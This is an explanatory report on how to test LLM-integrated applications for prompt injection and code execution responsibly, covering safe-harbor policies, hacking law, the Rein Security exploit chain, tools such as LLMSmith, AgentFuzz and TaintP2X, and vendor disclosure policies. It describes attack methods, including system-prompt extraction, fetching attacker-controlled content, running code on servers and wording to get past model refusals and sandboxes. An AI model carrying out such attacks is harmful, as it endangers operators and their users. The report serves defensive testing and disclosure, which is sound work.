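HackerOne runs disclosure and bounty programmes for other organisations and gives them standard policy wording. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which its customers can adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* treats good-faith AI research as authorised activity. It covers research on AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, provided the tester reports the research to the organisation while the programme is active.

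The organisation then promises to exempt the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service that would interfere with it. It also promises not to sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technical protections on a system in scope. If someone else takes legal action against the tester, the organisation will, if asked, make known that the tester was acting in good faith, as far as it has the information to do so.

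The next clause defines good-faith AI research as testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a possible flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome". Testers must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. Conduct that may fall outside the definition includes withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competitor. The statement tells testers to ask about anything they are unsure about.

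HackerOne's older wording, in its 2022 *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, covers conventional security research and differs from the newer wording in several ways.

| | Gold Standard (2022) | AI research (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw | To test for, evaluate, investigate or correct a flaw or unintended outcome |
| Terms of service | Waives conflicting restrictions | Exempts the research on a limited basis |
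| Main condition | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's guidelines | The tester reports the research to the organisation |
| New HackerOne programmes | On by default | Off until the organisation opts in |

A code-injection flaw is a security flaw, so the older statement already covers testing for one in an in-scope application. The newer statement helps testers who can't yet tell whether they have found a vulnerability. For example, if a chatbot follows a stranger's instructions but has no sink worth attacking, its operator might dispute that this is a security flaw, but it is clearly an unintended outcome.

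A tester who runs 300 trials and finds no flaw may be unsure what to report. A short message describing the tests would meet the reporting condition. It might also spare the operator an investigation, since the operator has paid for all the trials and may have noticed them.

Neither statement mentions the cost of model calls. HackerOne explains in its guidance for customers that adopting one doesn't add to the systems that a programme opens to testing. It also advises them not to withdraw protection retroactively or decide on their own what counts as good faith, but the AI statement contains neither commitment.

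The statement's biggest limit is that it binds only the organisation that adopts it. A small maths site may run on one company's servers and call another company's model. The site's operator can forgive a breach of its own terms, but not of the hosting company's or the model provider's. If the provider notices hostile prompts, it will see them coming from the operator's account, so even an authorised test could get the operator into trouble.

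Testers can also lose their accounts, even if nobody sues them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes AI companies suspending researchers who report flaws. For this reason, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a technical safe harbour to protect researchers' access, in addition to the legal one.

### How the law treats a tester who only costs money

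The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015) forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information from it. It also has offences for causing "damage", which means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A larger bill for model usage doesn't obviously fit that definition, because the service still works. If the tests use up the account's allowance and customers get errors, that probably counts as damage.

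Cost matters more under the Act's definition of "loss", which includes any reasonable cost to a victim, such as the cost of responding to an offence. An operator can sue someone who has violated the Act if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. At 47 cents a trial, model charges alone would reach that amount after about 10,600 trials. At $150 an hour, staff time would reach it after 34 hours spent working out whether a strange burst of requests was an attack. A tester who identifies themselves early may therefore save the operator more money than one who uses fewer tokens.

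Whether token charges count as loss is debatable. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court said the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. The Act's fraud offence also exempts someone who obtains only computer use worth no more than $5,000 in a year. That exception doesn't extend to the other offences, and an honest tester has no intent to defraud anyway. A tester who makes a server run code and reveal its settings is in a much weaker legal position, however little the test cost, because this looks like obtaining information without authorisation.

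Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline cases that consist of good-faith security research. Its policy, *9-48.000*, defines such research in nearly the same words as HackerOne's older statement. It also rules out charging someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking a public website's terms of service. But the department treats further access as unauthorised once the tester has received and understood a clear written demand from the operator to stop.

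The policy doesn't mention cost. It requires testers to work in a way designed to avoid "any harm to individuals or the public". A bill charged to a hobbyist's own card is arguably harm to an individual, but the same bill charged to a large company arguably is not. Prosecutors can charge someone with exceeding authorised access only where code or configuration, rather than a written agreement, separates the parts of a computer the person may enter from the rest. Language models make this distinction uncertain, because a prompt that tells a model to stick to maths could be seen as configuration or as a written agreement.

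The policy is also only guidance for prosecutors and creates no right that a defendant can enforce. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it has no effect on civil lawsuits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) adds that it doesn't change state hacking laws, some of which are even broader than the CFAA. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

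Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Officials consider exemptions every three years. In 2024, researchers asked for one covering studies of AI trustworthiness, including biased or harmful outputs. They had to show that the ban itself was likely to hamper lawful uses, under the standard in the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusal because the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their platforms, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Librarian of Congress followed the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

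This refusal matters less for code injection than it might seem, because an older exemption covers good-faith security research. But when the program runs on someone else's server, that exemption requires the owner's or operator's authorisation, so it doesn't help an uninvited tester. The exemption will probably be renewed. On 28 October 2026, the Register announced that the Office intended to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for medical device repair, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The cost of a test doesn't affect whether the exemption applies, because section 1201 is about digital locks.

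Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 sets no minimum loss. Section 1 makes it an offence to make a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised when the person lacks consent from someone entitled to control that access. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts by a person who intends to impair a computer or hinder access to it, or is reckless about doing so. A tester who used up an application's allowance might fall under section 3, while one who only increased the bill probably wouldn't. Neither the original Act nor the 2006 amendments to section 3 provided a defence for good-faith research, so a tester depends heavily on the operator's consent.

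### Testing without asking

Legal risk alone doesn't determine whether a test is right, because a risky test can be justified and one with almost no legal risk can be unfair to the person paying for it. For example, suppose two applications have the same suspected flaw. One is a free maths helper with no user accounts or stored personal data, run by a student who pays for the model calls with their own money. The other is a large retailer's shopping assistant that can look up customers' orders and addresses.

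Neither the retailer nor the student has agreed to let strangers run code on their server, and the retailer's size doesn't change that. But the retailer's customers gave it their addresses without agreeing to a flaw that exposes them, so it is hard to see why the retailer alone should decide whether anyone may test for one. The student's visitors have given the site only maths questions, so there is little reason to override the student's right to refuse.

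Five trials of an agent on a top-priced model cost $9.36, nearly half the monthly budget of a student operator who can spend $20 a month. Running 300 trials would use up more than two years of that budget. The retailer could easily afford 300 trials and would never notice the cost of five.

Testing the retailer's assistant calls for more caution than testing the maths helper because it could do users more harm. A test of the assistant might bring up another customer's address, which would invade that person's privacy even if the tester was trying to protect it. If a test crashed the maths helper, people would lose a free calculator for an afternoon.

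*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues for independent testing on the grounds that companies test their systems too little after release, restrictive terms deter outsiders, and foreign adversaries will find the flaws regardless. It also argues that safety testing adds no safety risk. That is plausible when a tester only reads a model's answers, but much less so when the test runs code, as the outage at MathGPT showed. The paper's argument concerns big platforms such as OpenAI's and Google's. It applies well to the retailer but poorly to the student, whose users have little to gain from the test.

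Some operators never answer. If researchers always had to wait for consent, an operator could keep a dangerous flaw hidden by ignoring its email. Computer Weekly wrote in 2022 that more than half of the ethical hackers in a forthcoming HackerOne report had found a flaw they hadn't reported, for reasons that included difficult organisations and legal threats. HackerOne sells services meant to fix that problem, so the figure should be treated with some caution. An operator's silence is a better reason to tell someone else about a suspected flaw than to test it. The student may have lost interest in the site, in which case every test charges a card for results that nobody will read.

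Attackers don't ask permission, and they now find flaws quickly. In April 2026, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let people buy goods from an online shop for nothing, and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes his worry about how many more people had found it and kept quiet. This gives the retailer good reason to fix the flaw quickly, but it also gives testers a reason to ask first, because the operator may already know. If eleven people each ran five trials on the expensive agent, they would cost the operator about $103, and ten of them would probably add very little. That expense would matter to a hobbyist, and testers could ask by email at no cost whether the flaw was already known.

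Testing the student's site without being asked is therefore very hard to justify. There is a real case for testing the retailer's assistant without being asked, but only if the test is small and stays well away from other people's data.

### Rein Security and the retailer

Rein Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, tested a retailer's AI shopping assistant in March 2026. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, Rein's researchers chose the target as part of an independent project. The article mentions no invitation from the retailer.

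They noticed that the assistant's product comparison feature fetched pages from outside websites, and got it to retrieve content they controlled. They also found that the app's ordinary search field had weaker filtering than its chat window. They used the search field to obtain part of the assistant's internal instructions and details of its tools, and then, by Rein's account, to run code in the environment behind it. Separately, they found Google Maps API keys in the app's decrypted traffic.

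Rein says it discovered the flaws on 12 March and reported them to the retailer on 13 March. It published on 16 July, 125 days after the report, and said the retailer still hadn't fixed them. It withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons.

Rein also said that it had modified no production systems, seen no user data outside its own test session and not intentionally caused a denial of service. Reporting within a day was good practice too. The researchers called their Android emulator "controlled", but they controlled only their copy of the phone app. Their requests went to the retailer's real service, and the word "intentionally" leaves open the possibility that they caused a denial of service by accident. Rein's stated limits don't cover how many requests it sent or what they cost, although for a major retailer the bill was probably trivial.

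Under a policy like IBM's, Rein would have had to stop sooner, probably once the assistant had revealed its internal instructions. In Rein's defence, running code showed that the flaw was far more serious than a chatbot revealing its instructions, and a company that left even that unfixed for four months might well have ignored a milder report. Still, the public evidence comes from Rein, which has a product to sell. Rein Security's *Rein Enables The Next Wave of Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) advertised an alternative to security gateways a month before Rein published a report on the weaknesses of gateways. Because the retailer is unnamed, outsiders can't check the findings, and customers don't know whether to stop using the assistant. The publication therefore did little to serve the customers' interest in knowing about the flaw, which was the best argument for testing without permission.

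Some researchers avoid testing live services without permission by working on invitation or on software they can install themselves. OpenAI vets and commissions outside testers, some for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. Noma Security's *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in Ruflo, an open-source platform for AI agents. Noma reported it privately on 30 June with a working demonstration, and the maintainers released a fix within 24 hours.

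### A rule for testers

Before testing a live service, a tester should read the operator's policy and stay within it if it covers the application and the kind of test. If it doesn't, the tester should write to the operator, explaining why they suspect a flaw, what they would like to send, how many requests that involves and roughly what the requests will cost. The operator can reply with a single word, and even if no reply comes, the message is already a useful report of the suspected flaw.

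A tester should not test a service if the operator refuses, or if it is a hobby application and the operator hasn't answered after two weeks and a reminder. If a company that holds other people's data hasn't answered by then, a tester who has a specific reason for suspicion can defensibly send a few harmless requests from their own account, using only their own data. They will have no safe harbour, and they should not run their own code on the server. That limit can be unclear. A maths helper runs calculations for its users, so asking it for the checksum of a made-up phrase is close to ordinary use, but asking it to list the server's files is not.

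Testers should stop at the first success and set a maximum number of attempts beforehand in case the attack keeps failing. Five attempts are usually enough, since an attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Testers need the operator's agreement to run a longer series, whether to measure an attack's reliability or to check a repair.

A tester should stop immediately if another person's data or a secret such as an API key appears, and should tell the operator without using or keeping it. The tester should also stop if the service slows down, returns errors or takes unusually long to answer, because a long wait may mean that an agent is looping at the operator's expense. If the operator objects at any stage, the test should end.

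A tester should offer to pay if the operator is an individual and the test will cost more than a few cents. For 300 trials of the mid-priced agent, the tester would offer $140, or supply a new API key with a low spending limit for the operator to use in a test copy. A large company will probably find the offer more trouble to process than the tokens are worth. Paying afterwards doesn't authorise a test, so the tester should make the offer in the first message. A tester can accept a bounty if the operator has one, but must never hold back a report until someone pays. HackerOne's AI statement lists withholding a report for payment as an example of conduct that may not count as good faith, and the Department of Justice gives no protection to people who look for flaws in order to extort the owners.

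## Testing for a known flaw without touching the live service

In a maths helper like MathGPT, the dangerous step is running the code that the model returns. The interpreter runs any code it receives, whether a model or a tester wrote it, so a tester can replace the paid model with a stub, a stand-in that always returns the same malicious code. The test then needs no model calls, gives the same result every time and sends nothing to the operator's server.

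This works when the flaw is in how the sink handles the model's output. It wouldn't help with the shoe shop's chatbot that called a customer a silly goose, because the problem there is the model's answer itself.

### A test that fails before the fix and passes after it

The pseudocode below contains a maths helper, a stub and a test. The helper takes the model and the interpreter as inputs, so a test can supply its own versions of them.

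```
function answer(question, model, run):
    code = model(TEMPLATE + question)
    return run(code)

function stub(prompt):
    return <code that reads the setting TEST_SECRET>

test "model-written code cannot read the server's settings":
    set TEST_SECRET to "purple teapot 58"
    result = answer("What is 2 + 2?", stub, run)
    check that "purple teapot 58" is not in result
```

Before the fix, `run` executes the code inside the web server's process, where the code can read every setting. The result contains the made-up secret, so the test fails. Suppose the operator then changes `run` to start a separate process without the server's settings or access to its files. The same code no longer finds the secret, and the test passes.

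A helper that crashed on every question would also pass, so the operator needs a second test in which the stub returns code for 6 × 7 and the helper must answer 42. Another test could cover the fault that hung MathGPT by having the stub return a computation that never ends, which the helper must stop within five seconds. That test needs its own time limit, or the unfixed helper will hang it too. Running all of these tests on a machine without the API key is also wise, because any model call that someone forgot to replace will then fail instead of adding to the bill.

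The recorded repair to MathGPT was a filter on selected prompts and a new key. With only those changes, this test would still have failed, because "What is 2 + 2?" would get through any sensible filter, the stub would return its hostile code anyway, and the interpreter would run it. The test should fail in that case, since an attacker needs only one wording that the filter misses.

The stub can't show how easily an outsider could get the real model to write such code. An operator hardly needs to know this to decide whether to fix the interpreter, since Pant and colleagues proved that no safeguard inside the model can guarantee its behaviour. The answer matters more for deciding how urgent the repair is, and finding it requires calling a model.

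A careless tester can also replace too much. If the operator's application checks the code the model writes before running it, the test must keep that check, or it won't match the application people use. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (Kanchi, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes PoVSmith, a system in which an AI coding agent writes tests of whether a Java application is exposed to a known flaw in a library it uses. The agent may not replace anything on the path from the application's public entry point to the flawed library function. In the maths helper, the model is the one justified exception, because the test assumes that an attacker controls its answer.

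PoVSmith's results show that such tests are hard to write automatically. Across 33 pairs of an application and a vulnerable library, its agent correctly identified 152 entry points that led to a flawed function and wrote a test for each. Of those tests, 141 compiled and 84 triggered the flaw. A second model then judged from the logs whether each test had worked, but it was right about only 103 of them, so a person still has to check. When a generated test doesn't trigger the flaw, the application may be safe or the test may be faulty.

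An operator with an old copy of LangChain faces the same question of whether their application reaches a published flaw, although the flaws in that study had nothing to do with prompt injection. There are many to check, because *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 known vulnerabilities in systems built on language models. PoVSmith's agent started from an example test taken from the vulnerable library, so a framework maker who publishes a test along with a fix saves every operator some work.

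### Seven methods and their cost

A stub is one of several ways to test without running up the operator's bill. The table shows what each method would cost for 300 trials of the mid-priced agent, at 47 cents a trial.

| Method | Model charges | Who pays them | What the tester needs |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Reading the source | $0 | Nobody | The source code |
| Stub | $0 | Nobody | Source code that runs |
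| Recorded answers | $0.47, once | Whoever makes the recording | Source code and a saved trial |
| Local open-weight model | $0 | Nobody, but the tester pays for hardware and electricity | Source code and a powerful computer |
| Private copy with a capped key | $140 | The tester | Source code and an account with the provider |
| Operator's test environment | $140 | The operator, unless the tester supplies a key | The operator's help |
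| One check on the live service | $0.47, for a single trial | The operator | The operator's permission |

The live check comes last despite its tiny bill because a mistake there can affect real users.

### Reading the source for a path to the sink

A tester reading the source looks for functions that run code, such as Python's `exec` and `eval`, then traces back through their callers to see whether user input could reach those functions. In the maths helper, this takes two steps.

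*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called LLMSmith that automates the search. Starting from a dangerous function, it matches function names to find the callers, then their callers, until it reaches a function that application builders use directly. On 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, it found 51 paths in under a minute, and 44 of them could lead to arbitrary code execution. The average path in each framework was between two and six functions long, so a patient person could trace most of them by hand.

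The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in total: 19 allowed code execution and one allowed reading and writing files. Framework makers confirmed 17, and 13 CVEs cover the findings. Some later works repeat lower counts from an early version of the paper. For example, *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) gives 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks.

LLMSmith's search did much worse on complete applications. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, ran it on 20 open-source agents to compare it with their own tool, AgentFuzz. LLMSmith found 10 real flaws and raised 332 false alarms. In some of the false alarms, users had no control over what reached the dangerous function. In others, LLMSmith had wrongly connected two functions or missed a check that made the input safe. A rival team ran this comparison, but LLMSmith's makers had already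 described the first two problems.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces data as well as function calls. The tool treats everything a model returns as untrusted and follows it through the program to any of 236 functions that could do damage. A language model then discards paths where no user can influence the prompt or where a check makes the data safe. The tool found 27 of 35 known flaws, compared with 17 for LLMSmith and 7 for AgentFuzz. The other two tools couldn't analyse many of the cases at all, so the comparison partly measures coverage.

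They then ran the tool on 4,772 open-source projects and reported 101 paths in 75 of them. Their table of checked results lists 78 real paths and 36 false alarms. These counts don't match the 101, but they suggest that nearly a third of the alarms were false. The researchers reported 40 issues to developers, who had confirmed seven by publication, though the other 33 weren't necessarily wrong.

Reading a filter's code is a poor way to judge whether it works. AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow tool ComfyUI, checks model-written code against a list of forbidden functions before running it. Researchers still got the model to write code that used a function missing from the list to create a file. Replacing the model with a stub that returned the same code would have exposed the gap without a model call. Automated searches also fail to follow the code path in programs that decide which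 code to load while they are running.

### Recorded answers and local models

A tester who writes the stub's answer by hand may get the format wrong. Models often wrap code in explanations and formatting marks, which the helper has to strip before running the code. If the stub's answer has the wrong marks, the helper might reject the hostile code because of them, and the test would pass even if the flaw remained.

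Replaying a recorded answer from the real model avoids this problem. After a report of a successful attack, the operator may already have such an answer in the logs and would not need to pay for a new one. The operator should remove any keys or personal data from the answer before saving it with the tests.

A recorded answer stays the same no matter what the application sends, so it can't show whether a stricter prompt works, and neither can a stub. Testing the prompt requires sending it to a model.

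A tester can check for the flaw on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with no charge per token. They could leave 300 attempts running overnight, although the larger models need a more powerful computer than most hobbyists own. The main problem is that the live application probably uses a different model.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a mock ticket site whose assistant could reach an administrative service that outsiders couldn't. Their tests show how much the model matters. The table shows how many of the ten direct attempts of each kind succeeded before they made the prompt stricter.

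| Model | Check for a running service | Read protected user records | Make a forbidden change | Make a change that gives an empty reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

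The top four models are all open-weight, and each made the forbidden change every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never did, although GPT-oss is also an OpenAI model. An attack that succeeds with a local model therefore shows that the application will carry out an attacker's request if its model complies, but not that the live model would comply.

A failed attempt shows even less, because the result can depend on the model. A tester trying to read the user records with GPT-oss would have failed in all ten attempts, while Gemini returned them in seven.

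These numbers are less precise than they look because the researchers made all ten attempts in a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the attempts went on. Starting a new conversation for each attempt would avoid this. TicketOracle's makers also built the flaw in deliberately, so their results don't show how common it is in real applications.

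### A private copy with its own key

A tester who has the source code and an account with the model provider can run the application privately, using the same prompt and model as the live one. The tester pays for these calls and should use a separate key with a low spending limit. Before testing, they should check that the limit stops calls and doesn't just trigger a warning email. The copy has the same flaw as the original, so it should run on a disposable virtual machine with made-up secrets and no personal files.

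Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested their 20 agents in roughly this way, on their own server. AgentFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that tries many varied inputs to find ones that cause trouble. It first searches an agent's source code for paths to a sink. A language model then writes an ordinary-sounding request that should lead the agent down one of those paths, and AgentFuzz revises the request according to how close it gets. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts something harmless, such as code that prints the number 1, and checks whether it gets there too.

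The agents called risky functions in 828 places. AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, with no false alarms, and the researchers had received at least 23 CVEs for them by publication. Testing used an average of 0.69 million tokens per agent, which the researchers priced at no more than $6.90. That is a small cost for a tester, but on a stranger's live service the operator would have paid it and also had a long series of odd requests to investigate.

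To estimate what AgentFuzz had missed, the researchers examined 83 of the places it had classified as safe and found that one was vulnerable. AgentFuzz missed it because it tests one message at a time, and the agent stored the attack text from one message and passed it to the sink only during a later one.

On a private copy, the tester can inspect the application's internals instead of relying on its replies. Testing TicketOracle's empty-reply attack required this access, because only the server's log recorded whether the attack had worked.

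The tester can also find out whether a harmless demonstration makes the flaw look worse than it is. A model may write code that prints a number but refuse to write code that takes over a server. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues replaced their harmless code with damaging code, 14 of the 34 attacks needed extra wording to get past the model's refusals or instructions, and five needed a way out of a sandbox. All 34 eventually worked. Nobody should run this kind of test on a live service.

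Some flaws are unsuitable for any live testing. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes 36 flaws that let an attacker exhaust an agent's resources, found across 16 of 20 open-source agents. A successful live test of one of these flaws could cause the outage the tester wanted to prevent.

### Closed applications and the live service

An outsider can't make a private copy of an application whose source is closed, and an imitation may not have the same flaws.

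The operator can provide a test environment, a second installation of the application with invented data and its own API key with a spending cap. An outsider can then test the real template and filters without seeing them. The results apply to the live service only as far as the two installations match, so the tester should ask which version and model the test environment uses and which protections it lacks.

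Liu, Deng and colleagues tested live services directly. They collected 51 web applications, of which 24 had public source code that used a vulnerable framework function. They found the other 27 mostly by searching app directories for keywords such as "data analysis". Their requests began with simple arithmetic and progressed to system commands, contact with an outside server, and then a script that gave them lasting control of the machine.

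The researchers succeeded against 17 applications, running code on 16 and using SQL injection on the other. An attacker could take full remote control of 14 servers. The researchers switched to local copies only when demonstrating harm to other users, such as stealing visitors' API keys. They reported the flaws and withheld the applications' names, but their paper doesn't mention asking operators beforehand or counting what the tests cost them.

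The researchers' own results suggest that much of this live testing was unnecessary. Seven of the 24 applications with public source code weren't working properly when the researchers attacked them. Of the other 17, 14 were exploitable, so after finding the vulnerable function in the source, the researchers could have predicted the result correctly about four times in five. The sample is small, and newer models resist simple attacks better, but a local copy could still have supplied most of the evidence for those 14.

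The researchers exploited three of the 27 closed applications (11%), compared with 58% of the open ones, and attribute the difference to being able to read the code. But nine of the closed applications couldn't run code at all, compared with one of the open ones. Excluding those and the ones that weren't working, the researchers exploited 14 of 16 open applications and 3 of 12 closed ones. Reading the source probably did help, but the original percentages exaggerate how much.

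If doubt remains about a live service, the operator and tester can agree on one harmless check, such as asking for the checksum of a made-up phrase. LLMSmith similarly guarded against invented answers by giving each application three calculations that a model would struggle to do without running code, and requiring at least two correct answers. Of the 51 applications, 20 passed. The safeguard was worthwhile because one application had made up the contents of a file it was asked to display, and its developer confirmed that it couldn't run code.

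A correct checksum shows that something ran the code, but not where. Two of the applications in the study ran it in the visitor's browser, where it couldn't harm the server. Others might run it in a container hosted by the model provider. A maths helper with a good sandbox would also return the correct checksum, so this check can't distinguish a repaired helper from a vulnerable one.

To check the repair on the live server, the operator can put a made-up secret in the server's settings and let the tester try to read it, as in the stub test. If the tester gets the secret, the repair has failed. One unsuccessful attempt doesn't prove that the repair works, because the model may have refused only that time.

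### What only the operator can check

The source code rarely shows how the operator has set up the server. In Liu, Deng and colleagues' study, an attacker could gain unlimited administrator rights on four of the servers. Two applications already ran with those rights, and the other two servers had badly set file permissions. A tester working on a private copy would have missed these problems, but each operator could have checked for them in a few minutes.

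The live service may also have protections a private copy lacks, such as a filter the operator switches on only in production. A private test with a real model would then make the attack look easier than it is. The stub test would still be valid, because it starts from the assumption that hostile output has got past the model.

Results from a real model go out of date when the provider updates it, even if the application hasn't changed. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that their results apply to the versions available in April 2026. A tester should record the model's exact name and the date, and an operator who relies on the model's refusals should repeat the test after every update. A stub test is free to repeat and needs repeating only when the application or its server changes.

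An outsider can't run a stub test on a closed application, but can write one and send it to the operator. The operator would have to adapt it to the real code, which might take 15 minutes for a small maths helper. If the test fails, the operator knows that the sink is unsafe, and the outsider hasn't run anything on the server.

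## Where a report goes and what vendors accept

An outsider who has written a stub test still has to get it to someone who can change the application. Large AI companies publish an address for reports, but many smaller ones don't.

### Finding an address

The first place to look is security.txt, a file that a website can keep in a standard location to tell people where to report flaws. OpenAI's file lists its bounty programme, its disclosure policy, an encryption key and an email address for direct reports.

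If there is no such file, the company's website may have a page on security or "responsible disclosure". A reporter can also search bounty platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr. Addresses change, so a reporter should check that a programme is still open. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme and sent reporters to its bug bounty instead.

If the only contact is a general email address, the first message should say that the application seems to have a serious security flaw and ask where to send the details, because a whole support team may read that inbox. The maker of a hobby application may have left a name on a launch page or in a code repository. If not, the hosting company may be able to pass on a message. Stumpp told both the MathGPT team and Streamlit, which hosted MathGPT.

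### The application, the framework or the model

A report should go to whoever maintains the component that needs to change. If the operator's own code runs whatever the model writes, the report should go to the operator. If a framework component runs it, the report should go to both the framework maker and the operator, who can switch the component off before a fix is ready. If the model's answer is itself the harm and no sink is involved, the report should go to the model provider.

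A stub test, which replaces the model's output with a fixed hostile answer, helps decide where to send a report. If that answer still does damage, changing the model won't repair the application. If the framework's own example fails the same test without any of the operator's code, the fault is in the framework.

Some companies build these distinctions into their rules. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even if they found them through Copilot. In a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot that ran in February and March 2026, Microsoft also excluded badly designed agents that users had built, so reports about those agents should go to their creators.

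Sending a report to the wrong company can waste weeks, but sending it to the wrong programme at the right company does little harm, since Microsoft and OpenAI both move reports between their own programmes.

Some flaws need reports to two companies because neither can make the other's repair. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI's community forum through a flaw in Discourse, the forum software. They found login tokens there that also worked for OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Discourse fixed its software on the day it heard about the flaw, while OpenAI revoked the tokens and narrowed what such tokens could do, according to Mint's *Indian-origin researchers used Claude AI to hack OpenAI’s systems*.

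A framework maker may also have stopped taking reports. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products under one of its bounty programmes because of a rise in automated, mostly invalid submissions. The pause will last until the end of the year, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

Operators often don't reveal which model they use. In that case, a reporter should send the report to the operator and ask them to forward it if the flaw turns out to be in the model. Asking the chatbot which model it uses is a poor alternative, because the answer may be wrong and the operator pays for the query. The model's name hardly matters if the flaw is in the sink, the code that acts on the model's output.

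If the reporter suspects the flaw is in the model, they can use their own accounts to try the same text on a few providers' models. If it works on one provider's model, they can report it to that provider without naming the application, which may still be vulnerable.

### The policies of 264 vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting any kind of flaw.

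The researchers took the companies from nine product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, such as those for AI code assistants and model providers. For each company, they searched security.txt files, bounty platforms and the web, then checked its own site. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying. Another 21 companies gave only an email address or a similar contact.

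This produced 168 documents, which the researchers divided into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws or AI products. The researchers split those companies' text about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. To check the labels, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. One researcher then labelled the rest.

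The policies mentioned particular kinds of AI flaw 140 times. The table shows how often companies placed some of these flaws in or out of scope. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
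| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws they defined by damage to a system, such as exposed data. These were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. A reporter who finds a flaw like MathGPT's should therefore first describe it as "visitors can run code on your server" and explain the prompt injection later in the report.

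Resource consumption came up only twice. Someone who discovers that a single request can cost the operator $15 will rarely find a policy that covers it, so their report needs to show how they calculated the cost.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. They call 46 proactive because these companies tell reporters what to do with AI flaws. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, also gave explanations or examples. Another 29 mostly listed products or types of flaw, and eight sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

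The largest group was 115 companies that had somewhere to send reports but didn't mention AI in their policies. A report to one of them may still succeed. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, didn't mention AI in its policy, but it had fixed a flaw that let prompt injection run code. Some companies in this group use platforms such as HackerOne, where the submission form has a category for AI flaws even if the company's policy doesn't mention them.

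The label "restrictive" is a little misleading for the remaining 103 companies, because only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel for anything, and some may be young companies that haven't set one up.

Eight companies said they excluded AI flaws because they lacked demonstrable impact, seven because the behaviour was expected, five because such flaws were hard to reproduce, and four because they considered the risk low. Only two said they couldn't patch the problem. Reporters can address most of these objections by showing what an attacker gains and how often the attack works.

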